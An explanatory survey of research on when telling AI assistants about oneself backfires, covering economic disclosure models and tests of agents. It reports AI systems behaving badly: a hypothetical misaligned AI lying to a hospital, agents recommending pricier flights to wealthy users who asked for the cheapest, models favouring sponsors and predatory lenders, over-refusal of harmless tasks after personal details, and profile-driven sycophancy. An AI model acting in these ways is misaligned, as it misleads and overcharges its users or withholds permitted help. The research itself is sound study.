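Here the user is the sender. Suppose a health insurer's assistant decides how much physiotherapy to approve, on a scale from 0 to 1. A patient's need $t$ is equally likely to be anywhere on that scale. The insurer wants to approve exactly $t$, while the patient wants $t + 0.1$. Each side's loss is the squared difference between the amount it wants and the amount approved.

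Exact honesty can't last in this setting. If the assistant believed precise claims, every patient would add 0.1, and the assistant would learn to subtract it. Vaguer claims can remain credible. Sobel and Crawford showed that in equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the truth. With a gap of 0.1, the most informative equilibrium has two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The assistant approves the midpoint of the reported interval, either 0.15 or 0.65. A patient whose need is exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between those amounts, and so is indifferent between the messages. Every other patient prefers the true message.

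Without any conversation, the assistant would approve 0.5 for everybody, and patients would have an average loss of about 0.093. The two messages reduce this to about 0.041, but they leave a quarter of patients worse off, those whose need lies between 0.225 and 0.475. For example, someone with a need of 0.4 wants 0.5, which they would have got without the conversation, and instead gets 0.65. Patients would therefore agree to the conversation before learning their own need, so the *ex ante* participation constraint holds, but some would refuse once they knew it, so the *interim* constraint fails.

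These patients can't avoid this by staying silent while everyone else answers. If silence still earned 0.5, these patients, and only these, would choose it. The assistant would then infer that silent patients have needs between 0.225 and 0.475, and would start approving about 0.35. The amount a silent patient gets therefore depends on who else stays silent. A patient deciding whether to answer a question has to compare answering with what the assistant currently approves for silent patients. An insurer or regulator deciding whether the assistant should ask at all has to compare the results with those of an assistant that asks nobody.

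The size of the gap sets how much the conversation can carry. In this uniform case, an equilibrium with $n$ distinct messages exists only if

$$2b\,n(n-1) < 1$$

where $b$ is the gap. A gap of 0.05 allows three messages and a gap of 0.1 allows two. At 0.25 or more only one is left, so talking tells the assistant nothing. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found incorrect steps in the 1982 proof that such equilibria exist, and supplied a correct proof of the same theorem.

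The theory probably overstates how guarded people are. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (Cai and Wang, 2006) reports laboratory experiments in which senders consistently revealed more of the truth than the theory predicts. The experiments did confirm that less information gets through as interests diverge, and average payoffs were close to the predictions.

### Blurring only what the two sides disagree about

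Most people have more than one thing to disclose, and they rarely disagree with a system about all of it. *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues, 2026) extends the 1982 model to users who choose what data to release to a system that will learn from it. In the paper's running example, a lender learns to score loan applications, and the user wants income and credit score to carry somewhat more weight than the lender wants them to.

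One model represents what the system would learn from the user's true data as a point in a space with many dimensions. The user's and the system's interests conflict along one direction in that space and agree in every direction at right angles to it. Under certain conditions, there is an equilibrium in which the user reveals the exact position in the directions of agreement, but only an interval along the direction of conflict. For instance, a shopper and a shoe shop both gain if the shop knows the shopper's size, but they disagree about how much the shopper should spend. In this equilibrium, the shopper would state the exact size but give the budget only as a range.

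The main condition is that the two parts are statistically independent. If taste in shoes correlates with income, an exact description of the taste also reveals the budget. Independence is a demanding assumption for an AI agent with access to an inbox. The next section covers tests of how much agents reveal about willingness to pay. In the model, both sides also know exactly how far their aims differ, but a user of a sponsored assistant usually cannot find this out.

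Aryal and colleagues tested strategic release on four datasets about credit, income, school admissions and loans, each with two kinds of learning system. They compared it with silence, represented by a report that the learner ignores. As they varied the size of the conflict, strategic release gave a higher average result than silence in all eight combinations of dataset and learner. The gains were uneven, and in one combination it beat silence in only half the trials. When they added noise to what the learner received, strategic release did worse than silence on the income data. The users' preferences in these tests were formulas, so the results show that the method can work but not that people could carry it out.

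### A seller that wants the user's money

A buyer and a seller have directly opposed aims over the price of a product, since each dollar the buyer saves is a dollar the seller loses. Suppose a seller with no costs faces a buyer who is equally likely to value the product at $90 or $50, and the seller doesn't know which. A price of $50 always leads to a sale, while a price of $90 leads to a sale half the time and brings in $45 on average. The seller therefore charges $50, and a buyer who values the product at $90 gains $40. If that buyer discloses their value, the seller charges $90 and the buyer gains nothing.

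If the lower value is $30 instead of $50, a price of $30 would bring in $30 and a price of $90 would still bring in $45. The uninformed seller therefore charges $90, and the buyer who values the product at $30 doesn't buy it. Disclosure lets this buyer get the product, because the seller would rather sell to them at $30 than not at all.

| Possible values | Buyer's own value | Price without disclosure | Buyer keeps | Price with disclosure | Buyer keeps |
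|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90 or $50 | $90 | $50 | $40 | $90 | $0 |
| $90 or $50 | $50 | $50 | $0 | $50 | $0 |
| $90 or $30 | $90 | $90 | $0 | $90 | $0 |
| $90 or $30 | $30 | $90 (no sale) | $0 | $30 | $0 |

The newly included buyer gets the product but pays all it is worth to them. The seller gets the whole gain, as average revenue rises from $45 to $60. A buyer benefits from disclosure only if the seller remains somewhat uncertain or has a competitor. The example assumes that the seller believes the disclosure and can set a separate price for each person.

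### How silence becomes informative

If the seller in the earlier example offers a $1 discount to anyone who can prove that they value the product at $50 rather than $90, all the buyers with the lower value accept. The seller can then conclude that anyone who offers no proof values the product at $90, and raises the price for those buyers to $90. Each of them loses $40 because of what other people disclosed, even though they disclosed nothing themselves.

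Economists call this process unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a classic analysis of it in 1981. With many possible values, it can happen step by step. The people with the most favourable facts reveal them, which makes silence look worse and gives the people with the next most favourable facts a reason to speak, until staying silent no longer helps anyone. Unravelling requires people to prove what they reveal, because in cheap talk anyone could claim to value the product at $50.

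*Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2023) shows that unravelling isn't inevitable in pricing. Suppose a single seller faces a buyer whose value for the product is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. An uninformed seller charges $50. Suppose first that the buyer can either prove their exact value or say nothing, much like accepting or refusing all tracking. In one equilibrium, the seller takes silence as a sign that the buyer values the product at $100, so everyone discloses and pays their full value. In another, nobody discloses and the price stays at $50. Buyers with low values have no strong reason to disclose in the second equilibrium, because a buyer who reveals their exact value pays all of it.

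There are many equilibria between these two, and none leaves any buyer better off than if disclosure were impossible. Whatever price the seller charges silent buyers, anyone who values the product at more than that price stays silent, because the seller would charge them their full valuation if they disclosed it. The silent group therefore always includes the buyers who value the product most, and the seller never has a reason to charge silent buyers less than $50.

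Partial disclosure changes this. In an equilibrium that Ali and colleagues name after Zeno's paradox, buyers prove only which range contains their value, and each range is half as wide as the one above it:

- between $50 and $100, for a price of $50
- between $25 and $50, for a price of $25
- between $12.50 and $25, for a price of $12.50, and so on down.

Within each range, the seller earns most by charging the lowest value in it and selling to everyone. A buyer who values the product at $40 would not have bought it at $50 but now pays $25 and gains $15. Nobody loses, since buyers in the top range still pay $50. Buyers' average gain rises from $12.50 to about $16.70, and the seller's average revenue from $25 to about $33.30. Buyers in the top range would like a lower price but can't prove that their value is in a lower range. Discounts for students and pensioners work similarly, with a third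 party vouching for the buyer.

Competition can make even all-or-nothing disclosure useful. Ali and colleagues place two shops at opposite ends of a two-mile road. A shopper somewhere between them must buy from one of the shops and pays $1 a mile to travel. Distance can also stand for a difference in taste. If neither shop knows where the shopper is, both charge $2, and a shopper in the exact middle spends $3 including travel. If that shopper proves their location to both shops, the shops compete the price down to their cost, which is zero here, and the shopper spends only the $1 for travel. A shopper close to one shop does best to reveal their location only to the distant one. The distant shop then cuts its price to zero to attract them, and the nearby shop has to lower its price to $1 to keep them.

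This works because the shopper can tell one shop something without the other hearing it. An assistant that passes everything it knows to every seller would remove that option. The results for both markets also require buyers to back their disclosures with proof that the sellers trust. With a single seller, the results show only that an equilibrium good for buyers exists. Worse ones exist too, so someone would have to coordinate buyers on which ranges to disclose. The result is stronger with competing sellers, where Ali and colleagues find that buyers do better than under uniform prices even in the worst equilibrium of a certain class.

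### Sharing too much when prices are the same for everyone

A seller's promise not to use personal data for pricing can leave shoppers worse off. Ichihashi (2019), in *Online Privacy and Information Disclosure by Consumers*, studies a seller with several products that uses what it learns about a shopper to recommend a product and set that product's price.

In an example built on this model, a seller has two pairs of headphones. Each is worth either $100 or $60 to the shopper, independently and with equal probability, and the shopper learns a pair's value only when the seller shows it to them. The shopper has three privacy settings. If the two pairs differ in value, the seller recommends the better one 50% of the time when the shopper shares nothing, 60% when they share a little and always when they share everything.

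| Shopper shares | Chance the recommended pair is worth $100 | Seller's best price | Shopper keeps on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | $60 | $20 |
| A little | 55% | $60 | $22 |
| Everything | 75% | $100 | $0 |

If the seller sets the price after seeing the data, the shopper shares a little. If the seller instead promises to charge everyone the same price whatever they share, sharing can no longer raise a shopper's own price. It still improves the recommendation, so shoppers are better off sharing everything at any price below $100. The seller expects this and sets the common price at $100. Shoppers then gain nothing from the purchase, although they would have gained $20 if nobody could share data.

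Ichihashi proves that under this model the promise never hurts the seller and never helps the shopper, and compares the result to a tragedy of the commons. Each shopper's disclosure slightly raises the price for everyone, including shoppers who disclose nothing. Limiting how much data a seller can expect to receive could therefore help shoppers more than limiting how it sets prices. This result is relevant to proposals for sellers to prove that their prices ignore personal data, which a later section covers.

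The result depends on the shopper seeing only one recommended product from a single seller. If shoppers could inspect every product, recommendations would be worthless and sharing would have no such effect. The result also assumes that shoppers choose their privacy settings before they know what they want. This seems realistic for a setting chosen once and forgotten, but less so for a direct request to an assistant.

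A platform can also gradually lead users to disclose a lot about themselves. *Dynamic Privacy Choices* (Ichihashi, 2023) models a platform that commits to weakening its privacy protection over time. In the long run, users lose their privacy and get little out of the platform but remain highly active on it.

### An AI whose aims are unknown

In the models discussed so far, both sides know how far their aims diverge. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies what to reveal to an AI that may be either completely on your side or completely against you. In its example, a hospital decides which patient attributes to show an AI before asking it who needs a risky treatment. Treating a patient who needs it earns 1 point, treating one who doesn't loses 1, and treating nobody scores 0.

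Suppose the hospital knows that 40% of patients need the treatment, but not which ones. It shows the AI an attribute that 40% of patients have, without knowing how the attribute relates to need. In the best case, the patients with the attribute are exactly those who need treatment, and the AI reports this. The hospital treats them and scores 0.4 per patient. In the worst case, the same patients need treatment, but the AI falsely reports that nobody with the attribute needs it and that two-thirds of the others do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the lie is consistent with everything the hospital knows. The hospital then treats the 60% without the attribute, none of whom need it, and scores −0.6 per patient.

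A rarer attribute limits the damage. If it marks just under 20% of patients, the AI can no longer persuade the hospital to treat the unmarked ones. The hospital knows that 40% of all patients need treatment, and it treats a group only if at least half of that group needs it. Half of the unmarked patients would be more than 40% of all patients.

| Attribute shown to the AI | Score if the AI is aligned | Score if it is misaligned | Best choice if the chance of misalignment is |
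|---|---|---|---|
| Marks 40% of patients | 0.4 | −0.6 | below 1/3 |
| Marks just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| None | 0 | 0 | above 1/2 |

In the silent baseline, the AI is shown nothing and the hospital acts on what it already knew. The attribute that marks 20% of patients has a smaller potential gain and a much smaller potential loss.

If the hospital also knows something about what an attribute could prove, Fudenberg and Liang favour attributes that can show that a patient definitely needs treatment but never that a patient definitely doesn't. Suppose 30% of patients need treatment and the AI is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. By their formula, the best attribute marks about 16% of patients. If the AI is aligned, all of these patients need treatment and the hospital scores about 0.16. If it is misaligned, about 16% of the patients treated still need it,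 because the share who need treatment can't fall below that level in any group, and the score is about −0.11. A misaligned AI can harm only a limited number of patients because the attribute is rare, while an aligned AI's advice is still useful because the patients marked may be very likely to need treatment.

By analogy, a person unsure of an assistant might mention a severe allergy but not share their whole medical history. The analogy is imperfect because a hospital can limit the AI's lies by checking its report against known rates of need, while an individual has no such statistics about their own life. The AI in the model is also either fully aligned with the user or fully opposed, and a commercial assistant is usually neither. Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment and repeated dealings with the same AI to later work.

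### The cost of being treated as average

Users who don't reveal their preferences can be worse off even when the system's only aim is to help them. An assistant that knows nothing about a person assumes they want what most people want, which fails those who don't. Park, Donahue and Raghavan model the assistant's choice between guessing and asking in *When to Ask a Question*.

In the model, each user has a list of yes-or-no preferences, such as whether to visit each of several sights on a holiday. Each user belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes but differs from their group on some items. The assistant knows how common each group is. It can ask about some items and guess the rest, and each question is as bad for the user as one wrong guess.

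Suppose that 90% of users belong to the larger group, there are ten items, and each person differs from their group on one item in ten. If the assistant asks nothing, it gives everyone the larger group's answers. On average, it then gets nine items right for a user from the larger group and one for a user from the smaller group.

Disclosure leaves that second user far better off than silence, even after accounting for the burden of giving two answers. If they volunteer two preferences that are typical of their group, the chance that they belong to it rises from 10% to 90% by Bayes' rule, and the assistant switches its guesses. It then gets about seven of the other eight items right on average. An assistant that maximises average welfare may still never ask, because most users would gain nothing from answering. Park and colleagues prove that if the minority is small enough, asking no questions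 can be the best policy on average, however consistent people's tastes are.

They also simulated the choice using 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, counting each question as 0.3 times as bad as a wrong guess. Asking four questions gave the highest average welfare but still favoured people with common tastes. As they gave more weight to the people who did worst, the best number of questions rose to nine and then to all ten.

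In the model, the assistant uses the answers only to match the user's wishes, so the user's only burden is the effort of answering. A person with unusual tastes who deals with a seller faces both problems. The buyer who valued a product at $30 went without it because the seller had priced it for someone else, and speaking up got them the product but saved them nothing. Such a person needs a way to reveal that they are unusual without revealing the most they would pay.

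## Tests of AI agents that choose for simulated users

Researchers can use theory to work out when telling an AI system about yourself might backfire, but they have to test existing agents to see how they behave. These tests often use invented users, so researchers can change one fact about a person and measure how the agent's choices change.

These tests can't show whether disclosure harmed a real person, because nobody takes the flight or pays the bill. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), which describes a test with synthetic shoppers, cautions that a model's choice of product doesn't measure the benefit to a buyer, and that simulated users don't reliably represent real people. A test can still identify a loss, judged by the user's stated wishes, if the request makes clear what a bad answer would be.

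### Higher prices for wealthier users

The $601 ticket to Chicago came from a much larger set of tests. Priyanshu and colleagues carried out about 325,000 runs with 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen families. The agents searched three catalogues of 200 options each:

- flights from Denver to Chicago, at $91 to $883
- health insurance, at $85 to $1,350 a month
- doctoral programmes in computer science, which ranged from costing the student $61,000 a year to paying them $20,000.

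In each run, the agent recommended five options, and the researchers recorded their average price. The 32 invented users differed in their finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Every wealthy user had a poor counterpart who matched them in the other four respects.

Fourteen conditions varied what the agent could learn about the user. In the baseline, it learned nothing. In the others, it received the user's whole profile in its instructions, looked up attributes with a tool, or read the user's emails, sometimes with part of the information blocked. Although agents could ignore the tool, 11 of the 13 models used it to look up the user's finances in at least 93% of runs.

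With the full profile available through the tool, eight models recommended more expensive options to wealthy users in every domain that yielded enough valid answers. (Some Gemini models often invented options that weren't in the catalogue.) Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest effect overall. Its recommendations for wealthy users cost $198 more for flights, $284 a month more for insurance and about $3,500 a year more for doctoral programmes. For GPT-5.5, the gaps were $92, $122 a month and about $760 a year.

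An agent can look up a user's finances without acting on them. GPT-5-nano looked them up in 87% of runs, but its flight gap was only $13. Qwen3.5-9B looked them up in 95% of runs and had a gap of $138. The smallest Qwen model had a gap of $14, but it looked up finances in only 30% of runs.

Compared with the no-information baseline, access to personal data raised the average recommended insurance premium by $172 a month for wealthy users and lowered it by $14 for poor users, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Flights showed a similar pattern. When users expressed no preference about price, access moved wealthy users' recommendations up by 36 percentile points in the catalogue's price ranking and poor users' recommendations down by 2.4 points, a drop that could again be chance. The agents apparently treated a user they knew nothing about much like a poor one, so withholding personal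 data kept recommended prices lower for wealthy users and made little difference for poor users. The baseline rests on only about 200 runs per domain, so the separate estimates for wealthy and poor users are less certain than the overall gaps.

The pattern was different for doctoral programmes, where access moved recommendations towards cheaper programmes for both groups, by 3.2 percentile points for poor users and 1.0 for wealthy ones. Agents tended to suggest fully funded programmes to poor users and higher-ranked ones to wealthy users. A poor applicant who cared more about a programme's ranking than its cost could therefore also have done better by staying silent.

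### Emails and blocked attributes

In the email conditions, each user had an inbox of ten messages, two for each attribute. Rich and poor users received messages with identical subject lines but different contents. For example, a message about the user's annual tax filing mentioned $847,000 in capital gains for rich users and $31,400 in wages for poor users. When agents could see only the subject lines, no model showed a significant gap.

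The table gives the difference in average flight prices between wealthy and poor users for five of the models, averaged over four kinds of request.

| Model | Full profile | Finances blocked | Employment blocked | Two emails | Whole inbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $4 | $224 | $248 | $59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $17 | $197 | $175 | $91 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | −$11 | $117 | $68 | $23 |
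| GPT-5.5 | $92 | −$1 | $123 | $149 | $41 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | −$2 | $25 | $13 | $5 |

On average, the gap was about a third as large when agents had a whole inbox as when they had a full profile. Several models showed a larger gap after two emails than after all ten. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that the agents opened the most revealing messages first and that the later ones diluted their effect. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could open only two emails, it chose the two financial ones in 97% of runs. Limiting how many emails an agent may read is therefore poor protection if the agent picks which ones.

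Hiding the financial attribute nearly eliminated the gap, while hiding any other attribute mostly preserved or widened it. For GPT-5.5, hiding the user's employment raised the insurance gap from $122 to $171 a month, perhaps because the model gave more weight to the financial information that remained.

The near-zero gap is not good evidence that hiding your finances solves the problem, because it follows largely from how the researchers built their users. Half of the users in each group, wealthy and poor, were executives or senior professionals. An agent that judged wealth by job title would still have steered executives towards expensive seats, but this would have raised the average for both groups equally and left no gap. Real people's jobs and addresses do correlate with their wealth, so blocking financial data would probably protect them less than the table suggests.

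### Asking for the cheapest flight

Priyanshu and colleagues concede that wealthy users who state no preference about price might like the more expensive recommendations. The flights recommended to these users were more often direct and in a better cabin, and the insurance tended to have lower deductibles and broader coverage.

This defence fails when the user asks for the cheapest flight. Given that request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights that averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for poor ones. Each figure is an average of five recommendations, and even the five cheapest flights could average more than the $91 minimum. But they would average less than $200, because about 50 of the 200 flights cost less than that. The models' responses also rarely mentioned weighing price against anything else, so a user would have had little reason to suspect that cheaper flights existed.

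These figures compare rich users with poor ones, so they don't directly measure the effect of disclosure. But an agent that knows only that someone wants the cheapest flight has no obvious reason to pass over the cheap ones, so the fare recommended without disclosure was probably close to $128. If so, disclosure raised the recommended fare for wealthy users by about $200.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was an extreme case. The corresponding gap was $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8, the model that steered most overall. Both models mostly followed the request for a cheap flight and adjusted for wealth when the request allowed it.

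A numerical limit worked better. When users asked for a flight under $200, the gap fell close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that agents interpret "cheapest" relative to what they think the user can comfortably afford, while a number needs no interpretation. Part of the improvement follows from the limit itself, because the averages can't differ by more than $109 if every recommended flight costs between $91 and $200. Users who state a limit also disclose information, which could backfire if the agent passed it on to a seller.

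The tests covered only single requests under a neutral system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). They didn't include an instruction to ignore the user's wealth, so they can't show whether one would have worked.

### Refusals after a personal introduction

Personal information can also make an agent less willing to help. AgentHarm is a set of 176 tasks that test whether AI agents will assist with malicious projects, and each task also has a harmless version. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) gave the tasks to eight models in three ways. Some requests contained only the task. Others began with a short introduction from a project coordinator who likes reading, films and occasional travel. The rest added a sentence to this introduction saying that the user had a mental health condition.

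For several models, refusals of the harmless tasks rose with each addition:

| Model | Task only | With introduction | With introduction and condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 13.1% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.1% |

The extra effect of mentioning the condition is uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.5, the sentence raised refusals by 8 percentage points, which would be unlikely for a single model if the sentence made no difference. But when eight models are tested, at least one is more likely to show such a result by chance. After Yildirim corrected for this, the increase wasn't statistically reliable for any model. The effect of the neutral introduction remained reliable for Opus and Haiku, as did the combined effect of the introduction and the condition, which was an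 increase of 18 points for Opus.

For those two models, this is a no-show failure, judged by the user's stated wishes. The user wanted a harmless task done, and a few ordinary remarks about work and hobbies made the agent more likely to refuse. No seller or sponsor was involved. The rates may overstate the problem for everyday requests, because harmless versions of malicious tasks can resemble the originals. A model that refuses more than a quarter of them with no personal information is also reacting to the tasks themselves.

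The cause is unclear. A model might treat a mental health condition as a sign of vulnerability and become more cautious, or certain words might trigger a safety filter. The introduction might also distract the model from its instructions. In a smaller test with three models, mentioning a physical disability or a chronic health condition didn't consistently have the same effect.

### What an agent reveals while shopping

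An assistant that serves its user faithfully may still reveal to a seller how much the user would pay. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had one AI agent buy wireless headphones from another. The seller's agent had five pairs in stock, priced from about $50 to $400. The buyer's agent received either a description of a consumer with no dollar amounts or a maximum budget that it had to keep confidential.

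The test used six target budgets, from $50 to $500, each with a matching description of the buyer. A graduate student for whom "every dollar matters" represented $50, and an audiophile with an expensive home listening system represented $500. The agents held 60 conversations for each budget and 60 for each description, or 720 in total. A third agent then read each transcript and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

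| Target budget | Estimate when the agent had a description | Same conversations with personal details deleted | Estimate when the agent had a confidential budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $88 | $91 | $111 |
| $100 | $104 | $112 | $155 |
| $150 | $163 | $173 | $185 |
| $200 | $260 | $241 | $185 |
| $300 | $377 | $366 | $211 |
| $500 | $510 | $486 | $222 |
| **Slope** | **1.00** | **0.93** | **0.21** |

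The slope is the average rise in the estimate for each extra dollar in the target. It was $1 with a description but only 21 cents with a confidential budget, so the third agent could barely tell a confidential budget of $300 from one of $500.

The difference arises because a description of the user shapes everything the buyer's agent does. An agent that is given only a number and told to keep it secret shops like a generic customer, while one that represents a struggling student behaves like a struggling student. In one conversation, the student's agent repeatedly questioned whether a better pair was worth another $40. An agent that represented an audiophile asked about technical specifications and didn't object to a $400 price.

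This explains why deleting personal details from the transcripts barely helped. Alavi and Nozari had another agent remove every mention of the buyer's occupation, lifestyle, possessions and finances, but it left in the questions about features, the comparisons and the reactions to prices. These were enough to keep the slope at 0.93. Rewriting the original descriptions without any words about money lowered the slope somewhat more, to 0.85, because the buyer's agent then behaved less distinctively.

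Part of the signal may have come from the seller's side of the conversation. The deletions were made after the conversation, so the seller's agent had already heard who the buyer was. For example, after one buyer's agent mentioned being a graduate student, the seller's agent suggested its two cheapest pairs, and their names and prices stayed in the edited transcript. The test therefore can't show how much a seller would learn from a buyer's agent that never mentioned personal details.

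Two other features of the design make the leak look more precise than it might be in practice. The researchers set the target for each description themselves, since nobody knows what the fictional student would really pay. A single model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also played every role, so the agent that read the transcripts and the buyer's agent probably shared assumptions about how students and audiophiles shop. Alavi and Nozari argue from theories of role-play in language models that the effect should be general, but they didn't test a second model. When they varied the wording of the descriptions and instructions in 450 further conversations, the slope stayed at about 1.00.

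The experiment shows how a no-show failure could begin but doesn't contain one, because the seller's list prices were the same for everyone and no seller used the estimates. A loss would also require a seller who charged more because of the estimate, as in the pricing model in the previous section. That seller would sometimes set the price too high. Someone who had only $50 would refuse the estimated price of $88, and both sides would lose the sale. Because the agent's behaviour is itself revealing, Alavi and Nozari favour defences that change what the buyer's agent knows or what a seller can observe. A later section covers these defences.

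### Agents with instructions to favour a sponsor

Unlike the agents described so far, the 23 models tested in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had a system prompt that encouraged but did not strictly require them to favour certain airlines. Each model had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.5 28% of the time.

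This kind of steering doesn't require disclosure, but its rate varied with what the user revealed. Each request included details that suggested the user was either privileged or disadvantaged. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of seemingly privileged users and 48.6% of seemingly disadvantaged ones. The difference was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 but only 2 for Claude Opus 4.5.

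The test had no users who disclosed nothing, so it can't show whether disclosing their circumstances made privileged users worse off or disadvantaged users better off. For example, if an assistant would otherwise push the expensive flight on everyone, mentioning that you are short of money might protect you.

Wu and colleagues also stated the user's wealth in dollars and varied the commission on the sponsored flight. Most models responded to wealth, but less consistently to the commission. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated this test with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed how often the model recommended the sponsored flight by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by 78 to 80 points. Part of the effect of wealth may be reasonable caution, because someone with $500 might not be able to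 afford the more expensive flight.

Poorer users did not always fare better. In another test, users asked to book a particular flight from an airline that wasn't a sponsor, and the researchers measured how often the model mentioned a more expensive sponsored flight. When Llama 4 Maverick reasoned before answering, it mentioned the sponsored flight to 53% of disadvantaged users and 31% of privileged ones. Gemini 3 Pro showed the opposite pattern, mentioning it to 66% of disadvantaged users and 93% of privileged ones.

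Wu and colleagues also had users in serious financial trouble ask for advice. The system prompt told the models to promote well-known predatory lenders when necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of the ten models tested recommended such a loan at least 60% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did. A user who reveals nothing makes little sense as a baseline here, because a person can't ask for help with money troubles without revealing them. The realistic alternative is to ask an assistant that has no sponsor.

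An advertisement can have a similar effect even when the model isn't told to favour the advertised product. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes *Ad-verse Effects*, a study that Mahmud Omar, Girish Nadkarni and colleagues published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026. The researchers gave 12 models 33 clinical cases written by physicians, either alone or immediately after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement. Across 258,559 responses, the models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the advertisement and 47.6% of the time with it. In four cases, the rate rose from 0% to 100%.

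The change was often from one medically appropriate treatment to another, and the advertisements did not clearly increase recommendations of unsuitable drugs. The influence would still be hard for a patient to notice, because the models mentioned the advertisement in only 29.9% of a sample of written answers. The study did not examine whether the changed recommendations affected prescriptions, costs or health.

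Omar and his co-authors varied only the advertisement, not the patient's details, so they measured the effect of advertising but not of disclosure. To separate the two effects, researchers would also have to vary what the patient reveals.

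## Tests of whether user profiles make AI models more agreeable

Information about a user can also change how an AI model answers a plain question, such as whether the user treated a friend badly. Many chatbots store a summary of earlier conversations, called a user profile, and add it to the text the model receives with each new question. The model then generates a reply that fits both the profile and the question.

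Suppose someone asks whether it was wrong to skip a friend's wedding and, according to their profile, they value independence and find crowds tiring. A model can use those facts to suggest an apology that suits them or to excuse the absence. Stating a view in the question ("I think I was right to stay home") can also lead the model to excuse the absence.

### Telling warranted agreement from sycophancy

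Counting agreeable answers overstates the problem, since users are often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore built a language-model grader that assesses the user's claim as well as the reply. It labels each claim as valid, partly valid, refuted, unsupported, contested, a matter of faith or values, or impossible for an outsider to verify, then places the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. A reply counts as inappropriate agreement only if it fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting. The grader agreed with the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 test replies.

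A user profile does no harm if it only makes a model more likely to confirm true claims. But if it makes the model confirm false claims, the user gets a worse answer than they would have without the profile, at least if they wanted to know the truth.

### Profiles built from real conversations

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied 38 students at American colleges who used a study chatbot in place of their usual one for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then selected ten disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all of which the forum had decided against the person asking. The method follows *ELEPHANT* (2025), a test of sycophancy in personal advice.

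Five models judged each dispute with no background, with a student's full conversation history, and with a memory profile extracted from that history. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic answers with no background, and the change in percentage points when the models had the history or the profile.

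| Model | No background | With conversation history | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

Gemini 2.5 Pro excused the user in roughly 75% of answers when it had a profile, compared with 30% without one. The results for GPT 5.1 suggest that a profile doesn't always make a model more agreeable.

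For three models, the profile had a much larger effect than the full history it summarised. Jain and colleagues suspect this is because they supplied the profile with a prompt telling the model to personalise its answer. Part of the increase may therefore come from that instruction rather than from anything the student disclosed. In a deployed product, the user would face the profile and the instruction together.

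Some models also became more agreeable after long conversations that had nothing to do with the user, with sycophantic answers rising by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini. Most of the effect of conversation history on these models may therefore have little to do with what users disclose. The Llama results are less reliable because long contexts often made that model produce gibberish, which the researchers excluded.

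The results for political views were different. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained possible government policies on topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without a student's history. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their own politics on a four-point scale. The history alone made no significant difference to the ratings. But when a model could describe a student's politics very accurately, students rated its explanations a quarter to half a point closer to their views than when it could infer nothing. Claude Sonnet 4 described politics at least somewhat accurately for 45% of the students, and GPT 4.1 Mini did so for 71%.

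It is harder to say whether this mirroring hurts a student, because that depends on what the student wanted. It helps a student looking for a policy they can support, but one who wanted a neutral explanation is worse off and might not notice.

### Testing whether the profile itself is responsible

Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated the effect of a profile from the effect of extra text. They wrote 3,298 messages that invite agreement, each in the voice of one of 953 fictional people, and sent them to 14 models. In the baseline, a model received only the message. In other conditions, it also received a one-paragraph profile of the same person, a profile of someone else, or a conversation of about 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process).

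| Text supplied before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Matching profile | +6.97 |
| Matching profile, then a long conversation with the same person | +3.53 |
| Matching profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Long personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Somebody else's profile | little change |
| Long technical conversation, no profile | −1.45 |

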